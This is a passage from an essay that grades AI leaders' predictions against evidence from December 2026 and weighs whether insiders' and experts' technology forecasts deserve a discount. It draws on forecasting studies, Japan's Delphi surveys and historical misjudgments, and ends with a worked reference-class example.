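Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected this "in late 2026 or early 2027", so by the company's own estimate it could happen at any time. The definition that Anthropic gave has several parts, three of which a grader can compare with current evidence:

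| Part of the definition | Evidence in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Better than people at solving open problems in mathematics, with no comparable record in most other fields | No |
| Can use every interface that a person doing digital work uses | Equals or beats professionals on 41.3 percent of freelance projects | Partly |
| Can work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks | Public models complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to METR (November 2026), an evaluation group | Partly |

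The period covered by the prediction has probably not started, because the prediction requires "most" disciplines and mathematics is only one. The companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, including those that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a grader who relies on tests of public models might date the start several months too late.

The definition could also be easier to meet than it sounds. A reader of jessicata's list pointed out that Anthropic's wording covers only tasks that last up to a few weeks, whereas discoveries that win a Nobel Prize take years. On that reading, an AI could count as powerful without having made a major discovery in biology. An advocate might then start counting the forecast period early and be disappointed in 2036. Someone who required a prizeworthy discovery first would start counting later and give the forecast more time.

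### The scorecard

The grades are as of December 2026 and ignore the word "may" in Altman's claim.

| Prediction | Capability | Adoption | Measured effect | Social consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Partly | – | – | – | Factor at least 1.5 |
| Amodei, October 2024: 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | Untested | – | Untested | Untested | Clock not started |
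| Altman, January 2025: agents join the workforce and change companies' output in 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | – | Missed the deadline |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | Yes | Partly | – | – | Factor 1.2 to 3 at Anthropic; missed for the industry |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025: a century of technology in a decade | Untested | – | Untested | – | Half of AI research not yet automated |
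| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | Yes | – | – | – | Factor 1 to 1.25 |

### What comes due next

The prediction with the nearest deadline is from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who said in 2025 that AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. No finite test could confirm that, and a horizon of 27 hours falls far short of it. Musk's claim about digital work has a deadline a year later and is easy to refute, because a single digital task that people still do better than AI would be enough.

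Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. A grader would have to choose a definition of AGI before then. Hassabis has said that "maybe" AI can help cure all disease within a decade or so, but this claim can't be scored because he said "maybe".

Amodei made a better prediction in his March 2025 interview, a few minutes before the one about code. He said that in two to four years AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. His Brier score will be between 0.04 and 0.09 if that comes true by March 2029, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if it does not.

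## How much weight insider enthusiasm deserves

Nobody can score Amodei's 70 to 80 percent forecast until its deadline passes, but investors and legislators have to decide now how far to believe it. Amodei is an *insider*, someone who builds, funds or sells the technology they make predictions about. There are good reasons to discount insiders' predictions, and also reasons to give them extra weight.

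### Why insiders might be wrong or right

The most obvious reason to discount insiders' enthusiasm is that they can gain money and status from it. A company head who is raising billions benefits from a bold forecast today and loses little if it proves wrong in ten years. Self-selection makes even specialists with nothing to sell optimistic, because the people who choose to work on a technology are those who expect it to matter.

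Insiders may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, a tendency called the *planning fallacy*. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment in which students named dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13, 19 and 45 percent, respectively, finished by those dates. People who make this mistake imagine the steps to completion and leave out unexpected delays. Yudkowsky recommends taking the "outside view" by asking how long similar projects took. Insiders also spend their days getting a technology to work, so they may pay little attention to whether anyone will buy it, regulate it or reorganize a factory around it.

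Insiders do know things that outsiders don't. An AI company can test a model months before the public sees it. Insiders also have some power to make their predictions come true, because they decide where money and staff go.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Money and status | Business people are more optimistic than academics, and people whose business is under threat are pessimistic |
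| Self-selection | Specialists are more optimistic than others, whoever employs them |
| Planning fallacy | Insiders are late on their own projects but not on other people's |
| Attention to the laboratory | Insiders predict what will work better than who will use it |
| Private knowledge | Insiders are more accurate than outsiders, mainly over short periods |
| Power over the outcome | Insiders are most accurate about things their own organization controls |

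Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code fits several rows. It came true a little late at Anthropic, where he had both knowledge and power, and did not come true on time for the industry as a whole. But this is a single case, and each of the larger studies tests only some of the explanations.

### Are specialists more optimistic?

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses two large technology surveys, one in Germany in 1993 and one in Austria in 1998. Both were *Delphi surveys*, in which organizers ask a group of experts the same questions at least twice and show them the group's earlier answers before each new round. Experts who rated their own knowledge higher tended to be more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government.

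This is roughly what self-selection and money would produce together. Tichy also found that specialists underestimated how hard it is to put inventions into use and spread them, which supports the explanation that they focus on the laboratory. But most of the deadlines in these surveys were still far off in 2002, so the study could show only that specialists expected more than other respondents did, not that they were wrong. People enthusiastic about a subject may also overrate their knowledge of it.

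Tichy concluded that survey panels should mix top specialists with people who know less. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, had argued from a Japanese survey that panels of only experts would be more reliable. They wrote roughly five years after the survey, which looked 30 years ahead, so they could not check most of its forecasts against events either.

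A more recent study can say who was right. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and by September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

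| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Average | 24.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

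Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts assigned about 2.5 times as much probability to the actual results as the other group did. Discounting the experts' forecasts as insider enthusiasm would have made them less accurate.

The experts were also more enthusiastic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but here their enthusiasm made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million, so the experts' forecast was 60 times the real figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

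In all six results, the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in one field and less accurate in the other. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. But these experts were mostly researchers, and few had a company to promote. The closest evidence on company leaders is Todd's comparison, in which the leaders were slightly too optimistic and almost everyone else was too cautious.

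### Are specialists more accurate?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting, which lasted almost 20 years. Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each one was. Big Think puts the total at 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts it at about 28,000 predictions. The smaller figure probably counts each set of three outcomes once.

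The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. This doesn't show that expertise is worthless, though people often cite it as if it did. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that "while experts are bad, others are worse." According to *Long range subjective probability*, which rescored some of Tetlock's old questions once their outcomes were known in 2022, reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. Experts did, however, struggle to beat people from other fields on questions in their own specialty.

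Tetlock's experts studied politics and economics as outsiders, with no product to sell and little power over events, so his work mainly tests whether knowledge helps people predict. It clearly does on some tasks. Werner and Zeidler (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate. But economists have seen the results of many similar experiments, whereas nobody has seen AI transform a civilization.

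Feedback probably explains much of this difference. *Overconfident Pessimism* points out that weather forecasters learn every week whether they were right, while people who predict technology may wait 5 or 30 years. Armstrong and Sotala list repetition and quick feedback among the conditions under which experts do well. By that standard, a leader who predicts next year's test scores should be more reliable than one who predicts what society will look like in 2040, because only the first leader gets much practice.

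In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala compared experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

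The similarity suggests the experts were not using much special knowledge, but it doesn't show they were wrong. AI had not arrived, so nobody could measure their accuracy. A 2010 forecast that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years puts its arrival between 2026 and 2035, which looks much more reasonable now than it did to most people then.

Simple rules are also hard to beat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of assuming no change or one of assuming the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen. The no-change rule would be useless for deciding whether a revolution is coming, since its answer is always no. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation.

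### Forty years of surveys in Japan

Japan has asked experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys look 30 years ahead, and their organizers have gone back to check the old ones. The Institute for Future Engineering, in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives these results for each survey about 20 years later:

| Survey published | Topics fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
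|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28 percent | 36 percent | 36 percent |
| 1977 | 21 percent | 63 percent | 16 percent |
| 1982 | 20 percent | 51 percent | 29 percent |
| 1987 | 16 percent | 55 percent | 29 percent |
| 1992 | 10 percent | 58 percent | 32 percent |

The experts' score appears to have fallen sharply, from 28 to 10 percent, if partly realized topics get no credit, but it rose slightly, from 64 to 68 percent, if they get full credit. The topics also changed. The experts expected about 24 percent of the topics in the first survey to be realized soon, compared with under 2 percent in the fifth. The share of topics about whether a technology would spread, rather than whether it would work, rose from 19 to 27 percent, and judges often rated those as partly realized because adoption is hard to assess.

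The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) is a newer check of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys. It reports that about 70 percent had at least partly come true.

That figure does not show whether the specialists' predictions came true on time, so their record is less impressive than it sounds. Yokoo (2011) explains in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that the judges of the first five surveys did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine. A technology could arrive 15 years late and still count as realized. The checks also did not compare the specialists with outsiders.

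Predicted dates for individual topics can slip. In 1977 the experts expected practical ways to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In the ninth survey, 33 years later, they expected the technique by 2023 and its general use in clinics by 2032. The predicted date had moved 30 years later, so the goal was only three years closer.

Some of the forecasts may have come true because people acted on them. Cuhls (2016) describes Japanese foresight as more about shaping the future than predicting it, and notes that a government strategy called Innovation 25 drew on the surveys. If officials fund the technologies that experts call important, more of them will appear. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the 70 percent came about this way. An AI leader's forecast may also help bring about what it predicts by attracting the money needed.

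### Insiders who expected too little

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew 28 months after the 1901 tests that had discouraged him, which gives a lateness factor of about 0.05. The remark is known only from later recollection, so it fails the rule that a quotation needs a document from the time, though Wright had little reason to invent a mistake.

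The physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark is better documented. On 12 September 1933 *The Times* reported his speech of the day before, in which he said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Rutherford led the laboratory where researchers had recently split atoms by firing protons at them, and he was right that this used more energy than it produced. He did not foresee the chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a chain reaction nine years later.

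William Preece, the chief electrician of the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had "a superabundance of messengers". He had a telephone in his office but said it was mostly for show. His employer ran the country's telegraphs, so he had an interest in doubting the telephone. He badly misjudged the telephone, but his comparison of the two countries remained accurate for a long time. Half of American homes had a telephone by about 1946, while British homes did not reach that share until the 1970s.

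The most famous example of an insider underestimating a technology is probably false. No document from the time shows that Thomas Watson of IBM predicted a world market for only five computers.

These men are memorable because they were wrong, so their mistakes don't show how often insiders are too pessimistic. Japan's surveys are better evidence, since their organizers chose the topics in advance. In the fifth survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to be realized only after 2010. By the end of 2009, judges considered 29 of them at least partly realized. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would take until 2015.

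The count of 29 is generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the whole survey that came more than five years early, but all 13, including explaining the neurobiological basis of human emotion, were only "partially realized". Still, in energy and space only one or two topics came early. If specialists were always too optimistic, life science should have had fewer early topics too.

Yokoo blames the survey method for some of the pessimism, because reporting the median hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only money and hard work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could date. That proof came in November 2026, 14 years after they wrote, with the help of AI.

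### Discounting a leader's date

A track record is useful only if it changes the forecast. The example below starts from Amodei's June 2026 estimate, which implies that powerful AI will probably arrive by mid-2028. The probabilities are invented to show the method.

Todd's comparison suggests a lateness factor of 1 to 3 for AI leaders' short forecasts. A two-year forecast then becomes two to six years, which puts the arrival of powerful AI between mid-2028 and mid-2032. Amodei allowed up to ten more years for a century of progress in biology, so the deadline for that moves from mid-2038 to as late as mid-2042.

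**Then separate the stages.** Each stage needs its own test:

- Capability: AI that meets Amodei's definition exists by mid-2032.
- Adoption: by mid-2037, such AI has led the design of at least half of the new drugs entering human trials in the United States.
- Social consequence: the US cancer death rate is at least 40 percent lower in 2042 than in 2032.

Suppose the capability has an 80 percent chance of arriving, adoption has a 70 percent chance if it does, and the social consequence has a 40 percent chance if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 22 percent.

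Each later probability has to be conditional on the earlier stages having happened. In this example the overall chance of adoption is only 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7), because the AI may never arrive. Someone who multiplied 80 percent by 56 percent would count that risk twice. Even someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the three stages should give the whole prediction only 73 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. Seven of the computing forecasts graded earlier gave dates for what machines would be able to do. Two came true on time, Minsky's took at least twice as long as he predicted, and the other four took more than three times as long. That suggests such a forecast has about a 35 percent chance of coming true within three times the predicted period. Drexler's assemblers, which still don't exist after 40 years, suggest a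 much lower figure. The estimate for the last stage could also be based on past campaigns against cancer instead. In 1986 the US National Cancer Institute set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, but the rate fell by about 6 percent.

| Reference class | Capability | Adoption, if capable | Consequence, if adopted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent forecasts by AI leaders | 80 percent | 70 percent | 40 percent | 22 percent |
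| Computing forecasts, 1957–1967 | 35 percent | 70 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Drexler's assemblers | 5 percent | 70 percent | 40 percent | 1 percent |
| AI leaders for the first two stages, cancer campaigns for the last | 80 percent | 70 percent | 10 percent | 6 percent |

No formula determines which row is right, because every case belongs to many classes with different records. This is the *reference class problem*. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recommends comparing a planned project with similar finished ones, because optimism and deliberate misrepresentation distort the planners' own figures. The choice of class matters even within transport. Across the projects he studied, railways attracted only about half the passengers forecast, while roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast. A new tram line could reasonably be grouped with the railways,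 but it is less clear where a driverless bus lane belongs.

The recent forecasts are the closest match for AI. The assembler row is a weaker match because AI already does some of what its promoters promised, whereas nobody has ever built an assembler. A reader might therefore weight the first three rows at 60, 30 and 10 percent, which gives an answer of about 17 percent. These weights are judgments, so the reader should publish them with the result.

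### Can four technologies support a discount?

Electricity, computing and the internet are in this history because they became important. Nanotechnology is a partial exception, since its most ambitious version never arrived. A grader who used these four cases to estimate how often promised revolutions happen might count three successes out of four, or 75 percent. But if promoters announced 40 revolutions over the same period and only six happened, the true rate would be 15 percent, and most of the failures would have been forgotten.

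Four cases would be too few even in a random sample. With three successes out of four, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent.

The same selection affects lateness factors, because an average over finished cases leaves out the predictions that have not come true. It also affects which leaders people listen to, since founders whose AI companies failed rarely get a large audience for their predictions. A range of 1 to 3 also comes from a period in which AI progress sped up. If progress had stalled in 2024, the same leaders would probably have a record more like Drexler's.

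Comparisons within one technology are safer, because the technology's success or failure affects both sides. The histories of electricity, computing and the internet can therefore still show that working machines came before large gains in productivity, or that an engineer who extended a measured trend did better than a colleague who promised a thinking machine. Similarly, in Arb's figures, all three science-fiction writers did better at predicting what technology could do than at predicting its effects. This evidence supports a larger discount for predictions of social consequences than for predictions of capability, but it doesn't establish how large either discount should be.

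Estimating how much later technologies arrive than specialists predict would require a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew which would succeed. Japan's first five surveys contain 4,320 such topics, including many that failed and some that appear in several surveys. They mainly lack the year each topic came true, if it did. Even approximate years for a random sample of a few hundred topics would give a lateness factor for specialists that did not depend on four famous technologies.
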